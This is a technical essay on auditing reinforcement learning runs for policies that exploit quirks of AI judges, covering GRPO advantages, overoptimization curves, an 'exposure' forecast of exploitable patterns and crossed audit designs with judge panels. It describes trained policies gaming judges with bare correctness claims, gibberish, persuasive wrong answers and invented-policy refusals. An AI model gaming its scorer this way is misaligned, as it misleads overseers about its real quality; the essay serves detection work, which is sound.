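# Detecting when a trained policy exploits the quirks of an AI judge

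## What a rising judge score can mean

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, something scores them, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. An ordinary program can score mathematics answers or code by checking the final result or running tests. Medical advice, essays and answers to most everyday requests can't be checked this way, so developers now often use a second language model to score them. The model in training is the policy, its answers are responses, and the second model is the training judge, which some papers call the verifier.

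Judges make mistakes, and training reinforces whatever the judge rewards. If the average score rises during training, the responses may have improved, or the policy may have learned to produce things that this particular judge wrongly rewards, but a plot of the score looks the same in both cases.

### One round of training

A round starts with a prompt, such as a question about the side effects of a drug. The policy writes several responses, and the judge reads each one alongside a rubric, a list of requirements (criteria) that is usually specific to that prompt. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a common scoring rule. The judge marks each criterion 1 if it holds for the response and 0 if it does not. Each criterion has a weight, and a negative weight marks a fault, such as recommending a dangerous dose. The score is the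 total weight of the desirable criteria the response meets and the faults it avoids, divided by the total weight of all the criteria, ignoring minus signs in both totals. It therefore lies between 0 and 1. With weights of 5, 3 and −2, a response that meets the first criterion, misses the second and avoids the fault scores (5 + 2)/10, or 0.70.

Many recent experiments turn these scores into changes to the policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematical language model, introduced. GRPO compares each response with the others to the same prompt:

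advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A response is therefore reinforced when it scores above its group's average, whatever its absolute score. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) connects GRPO's large groups to this relative credit.

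Under this formula, only errors that favour some responses over others move the policy. If the judge adds 0.1 to the score of every response to a prompt, the group mean also rises by 0.1 and the update stays the same. Now suppose four responses are equally good, but the judge gives three of them 0.50 and the fourth 0.52 because it closes with a tidy summary. The fourth response gets an advantage of 1.73. It would get the same advantage with a score of 0.90, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. So when the responses to a prompt hardly differ in quality, even a slight quirk of the judge produces a full-strength update. Random errors are amplified in the same way, but they largely cancel because their direction varies from prompt to prompt, whereas a quirk pushes the policy in the same direction each time.

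After the update, the policy writes new responses, so the judge scores text that its own earlier scores helped shape. Because of this on-policy distribution shift, a judge that did well on the starting policy's responses may do worse 300 training steps later.

### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score for a response as a sum:

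score = quality + bias + noise

Quality is what the developers want the score to measure. Nobody observes it directly. Bias is error that goes with features of the response, such as a confident tone or a liking for headings, and noise is error with no such pattern. Over thousands of responses the noise averages out to almost nothing, which leaves

change in mean score = change in mean quality + change in mean bias

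Judge exploitation is a rise in the mean score that comes from the bias term because training has steered the policy towards responses the judge overrates. Wang, Hao and colleagues define "reward hacking" more strictly, as a rise in average bias while average quality stays the same or falls. The looser definition is more useful for an audit, because a policy can improve and exploit its judge in the same run, and the auditor wants to know how much of each happened.

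An auditor can see only the left side of the second equation, and moving any amount from quality to bias leaves the score unchanged. Wang, Hao and colleagues avoided this problem in experiments by adding their own bias, a bonus for a chosen feature such as self-praise, so that they could track the score with and without it. An ordinary judge's score is available only with its bias included, so auditors can't make the same comparison.

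### Four explanations of a rise

A judge score may rise because the responses are getting better. In *DeepSeekMath*, training with GRPO against a reward model (a model trained to output a score) raised accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set. Accuracy here is the percentage of correct final answers, so it does not depend on the reward model's scores.

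A policy that exploits the judge can produce a score curve that looks just as healthy. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on GSM8K with a judge that saw each solution but no answer key. For a policy of 1.5 billion parameters under a judge of 3 billion, the share of test answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.69 to 0.90 in 150 steps, while the share that was actually correct went from 0.61 to 0.59. One solution, which a stronger judge accepted, correctly works out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gives the total as 31 instead of 41. When Wang ran the same recipe with the answer key as the reward, this policy's accuracy rose by 0.054, so the recipe was able to improve it. For a smaller policy of 0.5 billion parameters, the answer key brought no detectable gain either. Flat quality alone therefore doesn't prove exploitation, since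 the policy or the recipe may be partly responsible.

Alternatively, the judge may apply the rubric without error, but the rubric may leave something out. Responses can then meet more and more criteria while getting worse in ways no criterion mentions. The National Research Council's *High Stakes* (1999), a report on school testing, uses the term construct underrepresentation for a test that misses important parts of what it should measure, and construct irrelevance for a test that measures more than it should. An exploited judge is closer to construct irrelevance. Mahmoud and colleagues found a case of construct underrepresentation, in which judges with the rubric preferred the trained policy and judges without it preferred the starting model. In the equation above, the effect of the omission still counts as bias because the score exceeds quality, but a better judge with the same rubric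 would not remove it.

Finally, the judge may have changed. Many developers use a judge hosted by another company, which can replace the underlying model. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve language models score 2,377 student essays and compared successive versions of several of them. All five version changes altered how harshly the judges scored work of a given quality, and the largest moved scores by 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. The essays were fixed and no policy was in training, so the whole shift came from the judging. The same upgrade in the middle of a training run would shift a score on a scale of 0 to 1 by 0.13, and somebody watching the curve could easily mistake that for learning.

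In this last case, judge drift, the judge itself changes, so an identical response gets a different score on a different day. Under exploitation, the judge scores any given response as it always did, but the policy shifts towards responses the judge overrates. Rescoring old responses will therefore reveal drift but not exploitation.

Several of the four can hold at once, and often will.

### The gold-model experiments

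Goodhart's law, which predates language models, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to study this effect carefully in language models trained on a learned score. Human ratings cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences between pairs of responses. They then optimised policies against the proxies and measured how the gold score changed.

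The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. To describe the curve they measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity that is zero when two models give every response the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. With d for the square root of this divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

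R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where R is the gain over the starting policy and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is β times d. The gain is back to zero at a distance e times greater, about 2.7 times as far out as the peak. (Gao and colleagues warn that the formula probably fails close to the start, where it has an infinite slope.) Larger proxies had a smaller β and nearly the same α, which pushes the peak further out and makes it higher. The size of the policy made little difference to where the peak fell.

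Gao and colleagues explain that if a proxy score were only quality plus independent, well-behaved noise, with no bias, optimising it would increase both quality and noise in proportion to their variances. The gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would never fall. They attribute the downturn mainly to distribution shift, meaning responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. They left out policies that actively manipulate the scorer because they considered their models too weak to do this.

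*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) closed that gap by repeating the design with language-model judges and GRPO. Under judges that gave a score straight away, most policies reached the maximum score of 9 while the gold judge's score eventually fell, and a bigger judge only delayed this. Under judges that reasoned before scoring, the gold judge's score rose too. But when the experimenters read the responses, they found that one policy had learned to refuse the request, cite a usage policy it had made up, and append a note praising the refusal. Both the gold judge and GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark, gave these responses high scores. A high score from a second, stronger judge is therefore not enough to show that a policy has improved.

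In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained with a penalty on KL divergence and found that the gold score leveled off instead of collapsing, but 41% to 66% of the final proxy gain was not matched by a gain in the gold score. A plateau in quality while the proxy score rises is therefore enough reason to check for exploitation, even if quality never falls. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) also accounted for the amount of data used to build the proxy. With M human-style comparisons and a KL divergence of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller. Past K ≈ log M, moving the policy further adds no achievable gain, and because the limit grows only logarithmically with M, even ten times the data extends it only a little. They tested this by selecting and reweighting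 sampled responses, without reinforcement learning, so the result plausibly carries over to GRPO, but the evidence is indirect.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that the problem comes from errors at the top of the scale, where the scorer has to tell excellent responses from very good ones. A judge's average accuracy may be a poor guide to its accuracy there. Averaging several reward models helps but does not remove the effect, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026).

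### The vocabulary of testing

Several methods for auditing a judge come from large-scale educational testing, which has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Its terms carry over fairly directly. An item (a single test question) corresponds to a criterion, and a rater (a person who marks the work) corresponds to a judge. The latent trait, which is the ability that the test should measure but nobody sees directly, corresponds to quality. A respondent (a person taking the test) corresponds to a single response, and groups of respondents correspond to the responses from different checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved at successive training steps.

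Item response theory, the standard statistical framework, links these through probabilities. As *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) summarises it, in the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends on the respondent's ability minus the item's difficulty, and a many-facet version can add the rater's severity. The models use logits, the logarithm of the odds, so a 50% chance is 0 logits and a 73% chance is about 1.

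When one group of pupils gets more test items right than another, the group may know more, which specialists call impact, or the items may favour it at equal knowledge, which is a measurement difference. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) shows why the answers alone cannot distinguish the two. The same problem arises when comparing checkpoints. The responses at step 400 could be 0.5 logits better than those at step 0, with the judge's treatment of every criterion unchanged. Or they could be no better, with credit on every criterion 0.5 logits easier to get. In the Rasch model, every verdict has exactly the same probability in both cases, so no number of verdicts from this judge can separate them. That requires outside information, such as a criterion known to work the same way at both checkpoints, which testers call an anchor. A badly chosen anchor will still produce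 a definite answer, but the answer will be wrong.

Schools also offer a close parallel to judge exploitation. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, a study of American school testing, found that in several states scores rose faster on the state's own tests than on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a low-stakes test. An auditor of AI judges would like to make the same kind of comparison, using a measure that the policy isn't rewarded for improving. Still, most published psychometric work on AI judges, including Sunkavalli's, has them score fixed texts, and a policy being trained against its judge is a harder case.

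### An invented example

Later sections will try out each method on the following invented run. A developer trains a policy for 400 steps, and the training judge's mean score on a fixed set of test prompts rises from 0.50 to 0.70. A reference panel of a few judges not used in training scores the same responses with the same rubrics, and its mean rises from 0.50 to 0.56. The panel's scores confirm 0.06 of the 0.20 rise, leaving 0.14 unconfirmed. The unconfirmed share, as Wang, Du and colleagues calculate it, is 1 − 0.06/0.20 = 0.70, a little above the highest value in their experiments.

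It is tempting to call the 0.14 exploitation. But the panel has a bias too, and that bias can also change as the responses change. Subtracting one judge's equation from the other's removes quality altogether:

0.14 = change in the training judge's bias − change in the panel's bias

Very different runs fit.

| Change in quality | Change in training judge's bias | Change in panel's bias |
|---|---|---|
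| +0.06 | +0.14 | 0 |
| +0.20 | 0 | −0.14 |
| +0.02 | +0.18 | +0.04 |

In the top row, the panel's score is accurate and the policy has exploited the training judge. In the middle row, the policy has improved by the full 0.20 and the panel has missed most of it, perhaps because it fails to recognise correct answers in an unfamiliar form. In the bottom row, some of the exploits that raised the training judge's score also raised the panel's, so most of the confirmed 0.06 is not real improvement. An upgrade to the training judge at step 200 could account for part of the 0.14 gap in the top and bottom rows, where that judge's bias has grown. An incomplete rubric could not account for the gap in any row if the judge and the panel apply it alike, because its effect would cancel out, but it would inflate the 0.06.

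## Checking the judge and the starting policy before training

Before training starts, an auditor can use the judge and sample responses from the starting policy to predict which of the judge's errors the policy is likely to exploit, then record the prediction and watch for that exploitation during the run. An auditor who waits until the score has risen has to explain the rise from numbers that are consistent with several causes.

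### Why a list of errors is not enough

The usual check before training is a static probe, in which an auditor gives the judge worthless responses and counts how many it accepts. The share of wrong responses that a judge accepts is its false-positive rate, and the auditor can measure it separately for each recognisable kind of worthless response, or pattern. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that many judges accept content-free answers, such as stray punctuation or a stock opening phrase, some of them more than 80% of the time.

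Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested 13 kinds of pattern on judges that compare a mathematics answer with the correct one. Two of these judges had 1.5 billion parameters, and one was a fine-tuned version of the other. Both accepted empty symbols as correct answers, one 24% of the time and the other 30%. When each judge supplied the reward in training, the policy exploited only the fine-tuned one. After about 450 steps with that judge, the policy's rewards diverged from a stronger model's verdicts, and the policy was writing single symbols or gibberish.

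A flaw in the judge has no effect if the policy never writes a response that triggers it, since training can reinforce only what the policy produces. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by adding flaws to an exact arithmetic checker, such as accepting any response that contained a certain word. When the word was a polite opener, accuracy rose and then stalled. When it was the name of a programming language, the policy learned to write imitation code with a made-up output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The outcome depended on how often the starting policy used the trigger and on whether responses containing it tended to be right. A later section measures this second factor with an odds ratio. The judge's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly, and training could collapse even when that rate began very low.

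High error rates can also be fairly harmless. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies. In one of them, a policy trained with reversed rewards for 40% of the questions scored 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. The errors were random, so the policy had no pattern to learn. Across the studies, the harm depended less on how often the judge erred than on whether the policy could find and reproduce the errors.

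### The exposure score

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combined the two conditions in one number. A pattern's propensity is the rate at which the starting policy produces it. Its exposure is the number of rewarded responses it can expect in each training step:

exposure = responses per step × propensity × false-positive rate

Suppose that the policy in the invented run writes 256 responses a step, and that an auditor has measured three patterns.

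| Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare claim that the answer is correct | 2% | 60% | 3.1 |
| Stock opening phrase with nothing after it | 0.5% | 90% | 1.2 |
| Gibberish | 4% | 5% | 0.5 |

A static probe would rank the opening phrase first, a count of the policy's habits would rank gibberish first, and exposure would rank the bare claim first. Each reward makes a pattern slightly more common, so it earns more rewards in the next step. If a pattern needs a roughly fixed number of rewards before it spreads, the one that collects them fastest will spread first, and doubling a pattern's exposure should halve the time it takes to spread.

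### Testing the score with planted patterns

Lyu and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The judge received the policy's answer and the correct one, and its verdict was the only reward. A rule-based checker, hidden from the policy, recorded which answers were actually correct.

Before fine-tuning, the policy produced the 14 patterns under study only 19 times in 174,760 responses. Even a judge that accepted every one of them would have given fewer than 0.03 rewards per step. The experimenters therefore fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of them with each pattern. They made three starting policies this way, rotating the percentages so that each pattern had each percentage once. Each judge's false-positive rates were the same for all three, so if a different pattern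 spread first from a different starting policy, the likely reason was the change in how often the policy produced each pattern.

Before training, the researchers measured the judges' false-positive rate for each pattern on 471 problems, and how often the starting policy produced each pattern in 4,000 sampled responses. They then did 36 main runs of 300 steps with seven judges, including three control runs with nothing planted. They counted a pattern as exploited once the rate of wrong but accepted responses of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points at two evaluations in a row.

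In all 12 runs where this happened, the pattern with the highest exposure spread first. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in 6 runs and the highest propensity in 2, and in 5 it had neither. The 12 runs came from only three starting policies, so they are not 12 independent tests.

A second measure, AUROC, is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one; guessing gives 0.5. On the 24 runs with the four main judges, AUROC was 0.974 for exposure, 0.937 for the false-positive rate and 0.847 for propensity. The false-positive rate does well here because many patterns are easy to rule out. If a judge never accepts gibberish, for example, both exposure and the false-positive rate rank gibberish at the bottom. Exposure is more useful for choosing among the patterns that the judge does accept.

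Exposure also tracked when exploitation began. In the curve that Lyu and colleagues fitted to the first exploited patterns, the onset step is roughly 280 divided by the exposure, or about step 90 for the bare claim in the table. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs. The values 280 and 1.92 are specific to their learning rate and batch size, so another developer would have to find new ones.

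Ten further runs tested forecasts that the experimenters had recorded in advance. In six of these runs, they planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data, and chose pairs for which exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions. The forecast was right all six times, and each onset fell within the predicted window, though always before the midpoint. They trained only from starting policies that gave a clear favourite, so these runs are weak evidence about near ties.

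The other four runs repeated earlier ones with an added rule that rejected one pattern, as a developer might do to patch a judge. Exposure identified the right pattern in three of the four, and the false-positive rate identified it in none. Blocking the pattern that had spread first in the original run delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, because another pattern took its place.

### Why exploitation appeared only on hard prompts

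Each run used either hard problems, which the original policy solved once or twice in eight attempts, or easy ones, which it solved five to seven times. Among runs with planted patterns, the policy exploited the judge in 12 of 21 on hard problems and in none of 12 on easy ones. Early in training, the judges accepted 14.7% of the planted patterns on both sets, so they were no easier to fool on the hard problems.

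The difference probably comes from GRPO's advantage formula. Suppose the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight responses, giving each of those a reward of 1 and the rest 0. An accepted response then has

advantage = √(7(1 − q) / 8q)

When advantages are normalized by the sample standard deviation, an exploit that is the only accepted response in a group of eight gets an advantage of 2.47, compared with 0.54 if the judge accepts six. In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the responses to hard problems and nearly two-thirds of those to easy ones, so an accepted exploit got about 2.6 times as large an advantage on the hard set.

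Averaged over accepted and rejected attempts, a pattern's advantage is proportional to

(false-positive rate − q) / √(q(1 − q))

which is positive only if the judge accepts the pattern more often than it accepts the policy's responses in general. Take the bare claim again, with its false-positive rate of 60%. Where the judge accepts 21% of responses the result is 0.96, and training strongly favours the claim. Where the judge accepts 64% it is −0.08, and training slowly removes the claim. The opening phrase, at 90%, gains in both places. On easy prompts the two patterns therefore swap ranks, which exposure alone would not reveal.

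In a secondary analysis, Lyu and colleagues multiplied this quantity by propensity, and the refined score raised the AUROC from 0.974 to 0.993. It also helps explain the one failed forecast. In that run, the judge accepted the favourite 30% of the time and an average response 26% of the time, so there was almost nothing to gain from the favourite. The refined score still did not pick the run's actual winner.

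The hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation. The experiments also covered only accept-or-reject verdicts. For a rubric judge, which gives fractional scores, the natural extension is to compare a pattern's average score with its group's average, but these experiments didn't test that.

### A more accurate judge can be easier to exploit

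The experiments included the two related judges from Huang and colleagues' study. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the original on ordinary responses (97.9% versus 93.3%). But on hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge from all three starting points and the original from only one. This is because the fine-tuned judge accepted a lone symbol on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. With the original judge, the highest exposure passed 1.92 only from the starting point that led to exploitation. Huang and colleagues suggested that their policy was too weak to exploit the original judge, and low exposure is a more specific version of that idea.

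Wang's experiments seem to point the other way. Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, judges that were better at telling right from wrong solutions before training tended to be fooled by a smaller share of wrong solutions later (a rank correlation of −0.69). But the exploits in those experiments were fluent solutions with a faulty set-up or an arithmetic slip. An ordinary accuracy test contains errors of that kind but few, if any, lone symbols. A plausible reading of both results is that a judge's accuracy on honest attempts helps it resist exploits that resemble flawed honest attempts, but we can infer little from it about how the judge will handle stranger outputs.

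### What the forecast can miss

Any list of patterns would also miss Wang's fluent wrong solutions. An auditor who can check answers can instead sample the starting policy and see which of the responses accepted by the judge are wrong. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, did this for programming tasks, using a small set of tests in place of a judge and about a hundred extra tests per task to expose the wrong programs. Sixteen samples per task predicted well which tasks would give false rewards during training (a rank correlation of 0.80). Yet those rewards did not grow over 400 steps, and the policy ended only 0.2 points behind one trained on the extra tests. This kind of audit can find false rewards, but it doesn't show how much damage they will do.

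Sampling the starting policy can also miss rare patterns. If a pattern never appears in 4,000 samples, its propensity is below 0.075% with 95% confidence, which caps its exposure at 0.19 in a run with 256 responses a step. With 4,096 responses a step, the cap would be 3.1, and the pattern's absence from the samples would not be reassuring, at least if the number of rewards matters rather than their share of the batch. The experiments cannot settle which matters because they kept the batch size fixed. EleutherAI, a research group, tried to estimate rare exploits in coding by starting a model's reasoning with text that led towards them and correcting for how unlikely the model was to write that text unprompted. Early estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. Their trend did separate exploits that later emerged from those that did not, but the test was an easy one that used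 fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning.

The timing also depends on the training recipe. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, collected 325 coding runs with deliberate loopholes and found that a policy that cheated more at the start did not always reach widespread cheating sooner. Changing the order of the prompts, the number of responses per prompt or the learning rate shifted the onset, as did repeating the run. These findings are compatible with the exposure results, which compare patterns within one recipe, but they mean that a forecast of the onset step transfers much less well to other runs than a ranking of the patterns does.

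Both factors in the score can also change during training. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model by self-play on a judge's verdicts. After one round, the frozen judge's false-positive rate on the model's wrong answers had risen from 0.65 to 0.89. The model gave about as many wrong answers as before, but they had become more persuasive.

Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the other pattern later replaced the first, although its starting exposure was only 0.9 to 1.5. Once bare claims fill most of a group, the average acceptance rate approaches their 60%, and only a pattern the judge accepts more often, like the opening phrase at 90%, can still become more common. The false-positive rate therefore becomes a better predictor as the run goes on, provided the policy still produces the pattern.

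All the direct evidence for exposure comes from one small policy, tested with planted patterns on mathematics problems with known answers. The policy belongs to the Qwen family, as do those in 44 of the 46 training studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed. The patterns were also easy to count, since a response either consists of gibberish or does not. A confident tone comes in degrees, so an auditor of a rubric judge would have to choose a cut-off before counting it. I would use the ranking to decide what to watch, but I would not treat a low score as enough reason to go ahead with training.

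### The audit in order

1. Fix the judge's version, prompt and settings, and the way the software extracts the text to be scored. Use exactly the same arrangement in the audit and in training.
2. List the patterns to test. Start with the published kinds and known judge biases, then add wrong responses from the starting policy that the judge accepts. Where no answer key exists, people have to find these.
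3. Sample several thousand responses from the starting policy on the training prompts, with hard and easy prompts kept apart, and count each pattern.
4. Measure the judge's false-positive rate on each pattern over several hundred prompts, using the wording that the policy actually produces. In Lyu and colleagues' audit, the rate for one wording differed from the average for its kind by as much as 67 percentage points.
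5. Record how often the judge accepts the policy's ordinary responses on each set of prompts, or their average score under a rubric.
6. Calculate exposure, and set aside for each set of prompts any pattern that does no better than an ordinary response. Keep those with high false-positive rates on a separate watch list, because they may take over later.
7. Repair the judge where possible, then repeat steps 4 to 6, since the next pattern in the ranking may simply take the place of the one just blocked.
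8. Write down the expected first exploit and a rough time for it before training starts. Count the listed patterns again at each checkpoint, and measure their false-positive rates afresh on the new responses.

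## Choosing the responses, judges and reference for the audit

After listing the expected exploits, the auditor still has to find out what the policy actually learns. This requires responses from several checkpoints, the training judge's scores for those responses, and scores from another source, the reference, for comparison.

### Every judge scores every response

The audit should use a crossed design on held-out prompts, which the policy never trains on. At each checkpoint, the policy writes a new response to every prompt, and every judge scores every response with the same rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues audited their runs this way, with 300 held-out prompts in medicine and 300 in science, a checkpoint every 25 steps, and a panel of three judges from different companies in addition to the training judge.

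The audit of the invented run uses 300 prompts, six checkpoints (steps 0, 80, 160, 240, 320 and 400) and four judges: the training judge and a panel of three. The policy writes 300 × 6 = 1,800 responses, and the judges make 1,800 × 4 = 7,200 scorings. That is far fewer than the 102,400 responses the judge scores during training, at 256 a step. The audit's expense comes from the panel's higher prices. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained against a judge that cost $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written, and audited with one that cost $3 and $15. If each scoring reads 2,000 tokens and writes 1,000, the panel's 5,400 scorings would cost about $113 at the higher prices. Using the more expensive judge for all of training would cost about $2,150, which explains why developers keep it for audits.

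A judge's mean score at a checkpoint depends on how harsh the judge is in general, on how good the responses are, and on any special generosity of this judge towards this checkpoint. Exploitation belongs to the last of these, which statisticians call an interaction. The crossed design isolates it by subtracting twice:

(training judge at 400 − training judge at 0) − (panel at 400 − panel at 0) = 0.20 − 0.06 = 0.14

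Constant harshness cancels within each bracket, and improvement that appears in both brackets cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If the developer saved money by having the panel score only the last checkpoint, a panel that had been 0.10 harsher all along would show a gap of 0.24, and nobody could tell that 0.10 of it predated training. Giving each judge its own sample of responses would preserve the averages but hide which responses and criteria the judges disagree about.

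In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges favour their own model family by having judges from four families compare responses written by models from the same four. The obvious measure of bias compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. This measure mostly reflected which family wrote better responses (a correlation of 0.95), and it made the Qwen judge look heavily biased, at 0.160, and the Yi judge unbiased, at −0.004. When the researchers compared different judges on the same responses, the Qwen and Yi judges both scored 0.076. An auditor who asks only whether the training judge prefers late checkpoints to early ones makes the same mistake as the first measure, since the late responses may be better.

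Reusing the prompts also makes the estimated change between checkpoints more precise. Suppose scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.25, and two checkpoints' scores on the same prompt correlate at 0.6. With 300 new prompts for each checkpoint, the change in the mean score has a standard error of 0.020. With the same 300 prompts for both, the standard error is 0.013. You would need 750 new prompts per checkpoint to get the same precision.

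### Why held-out prompts are not enough

Testing on unseen prompts, the standard protection against misleading scores in most of machine learning, guards here only against a policy that has memorised its training prompts. A judge that treats any response with headings as well organised will do so on new prompts too.

Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical prompts and tested it on 1,000 others with physician-written rubrics. These shared no prompts or criteria with the training set. On the test set, the training judge's score climbed to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. In a parallel science run, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. Liu and colleagues' near-maximum scores also came from test prompts. A developer with held-out prompts but only the training judge would have seen steady progress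 in all of these runs.

Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge could not produce such curves, because it would shift a whole curve up or down without changing its shape. They concede that a bias that changes with the responses could produce them.

### Stronger judges, panels, people and answer keys

Every reference measures quality with some error. References differ in cost, in the kinds of errors they make, and in how likely they are to make errors on the same responses as the training judge.

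| Reference | Cost | Main source of error | Independence from the training judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stronger judge | Moderate | Its own biases, which nothing in the audit exposes | Outside training, but often makes the same errors |
| Panel from other families | The sum of its members' costs | Biases that the members share | Somewhat better than one judge |
| People | High, and very high for experts | Disagreement, fatigue, gaps in knowledge | Best available for open-ended responses |
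| Answer keys and tests | Almost nothing per response | Blind to everything except the final result | Complete, where an answer exists |

A stronger reference is not necessarily more accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with medical and science experts' verdicts on about 3,200 criteria in each field. They used macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on the passes and the fails and has a maximum of 100. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, although each agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. The stronger of the two training judges scored 80. Experts agree with one another about as well as these judges agree with them, so disagreement among experts explains some of the judges' shortfall. Still, the panel's only advantage over that training judge was that training had never rewarded the policy for scoring well with the panel. The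 experts labelled responses from GPT-4 models, so these figures may not hold for a policy that has spent hundreds of training steps adapting to a judge.

People are also a noisy reference. For Awuni and colleagues' audit, three researchers compared 400 pairs of responses without knowing which model wrote each response. The experimenters dropped one researcher under quality rules fixed beforehand, and the remaining two agreed on only 266 pairs. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) paid online raters $2.50 a session, or about 42 cents per response. At that rate, one rating for each of the 1,800 responses would cost about $750, and doctors would charge many times that. A later section works out how many human labels an audit needs.

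Answer keys are the most trustworthy reference where they exist. Wang could show exploitation directly on GSM8K because every problem had a known answer. An auditor of a medical policy could include 50 questions with settled answers among the 300 prompts, though the policy may stay accurate on those while its open-ended advice gets worse. In a sensible audit, the panel scores every response, people score a sample, and the auditor uses answer keys wherever they are available.

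### What nine judges are worth

The usual argument for a panel is that different judges make different errors, so the errors cancel. How far they cancel depends on how strongly they correlate. If each judge's error has variance v, and the errors of any two judges correlate at r, then the average of n judges has an error variance of v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Independent judges would bring it down to v/n. The panel is therefore worth

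effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. However large the panel, this never exceeds 1/r.

| Judges | Effective number at r = 0.20 | Effective number at r = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 32 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| No limit | 5.0 | 2.3 |

The higher correlation comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven families as judges. Their errors had a correlation of 0.44 on a benchmark where judges choose the better of two responses. On 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each labelled by 100 people, the correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of these questions. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such question. Their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the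 time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

Hard questions explain only part of this. On questions where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation, and weighting their votes by accuracy barely helped. The best single judge beat the panel in three of the four datasets and came within 0.2 points of it in the fourth. However, finding the best judge requires knowing the correct answers.

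Choosing judges from different companies helps only modestly, because accurate models tend to fail on the same hard cases regardless of who made them. Kohli found that pairs of judges from the same family had correlations only 0.05 higher than other pairs on the sentence task and 0.11 higher on the preference task. The three most correlated pairs on the sentence task each combined models from different families, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60.

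Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, extended the test to 32 judges and got between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. They also found that replacing at most two judges in a panel of the five or seven most accurate raised their measure of the panel's diversity by 25% to 56% and slightly improved its accuracy. The judges they removed ranked among the top six individually, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. Diversity alone is a poor target, however. In a case Li and colleagues constructed, a panel became 14% more diverse by the same measure, but its error grew by 25%.

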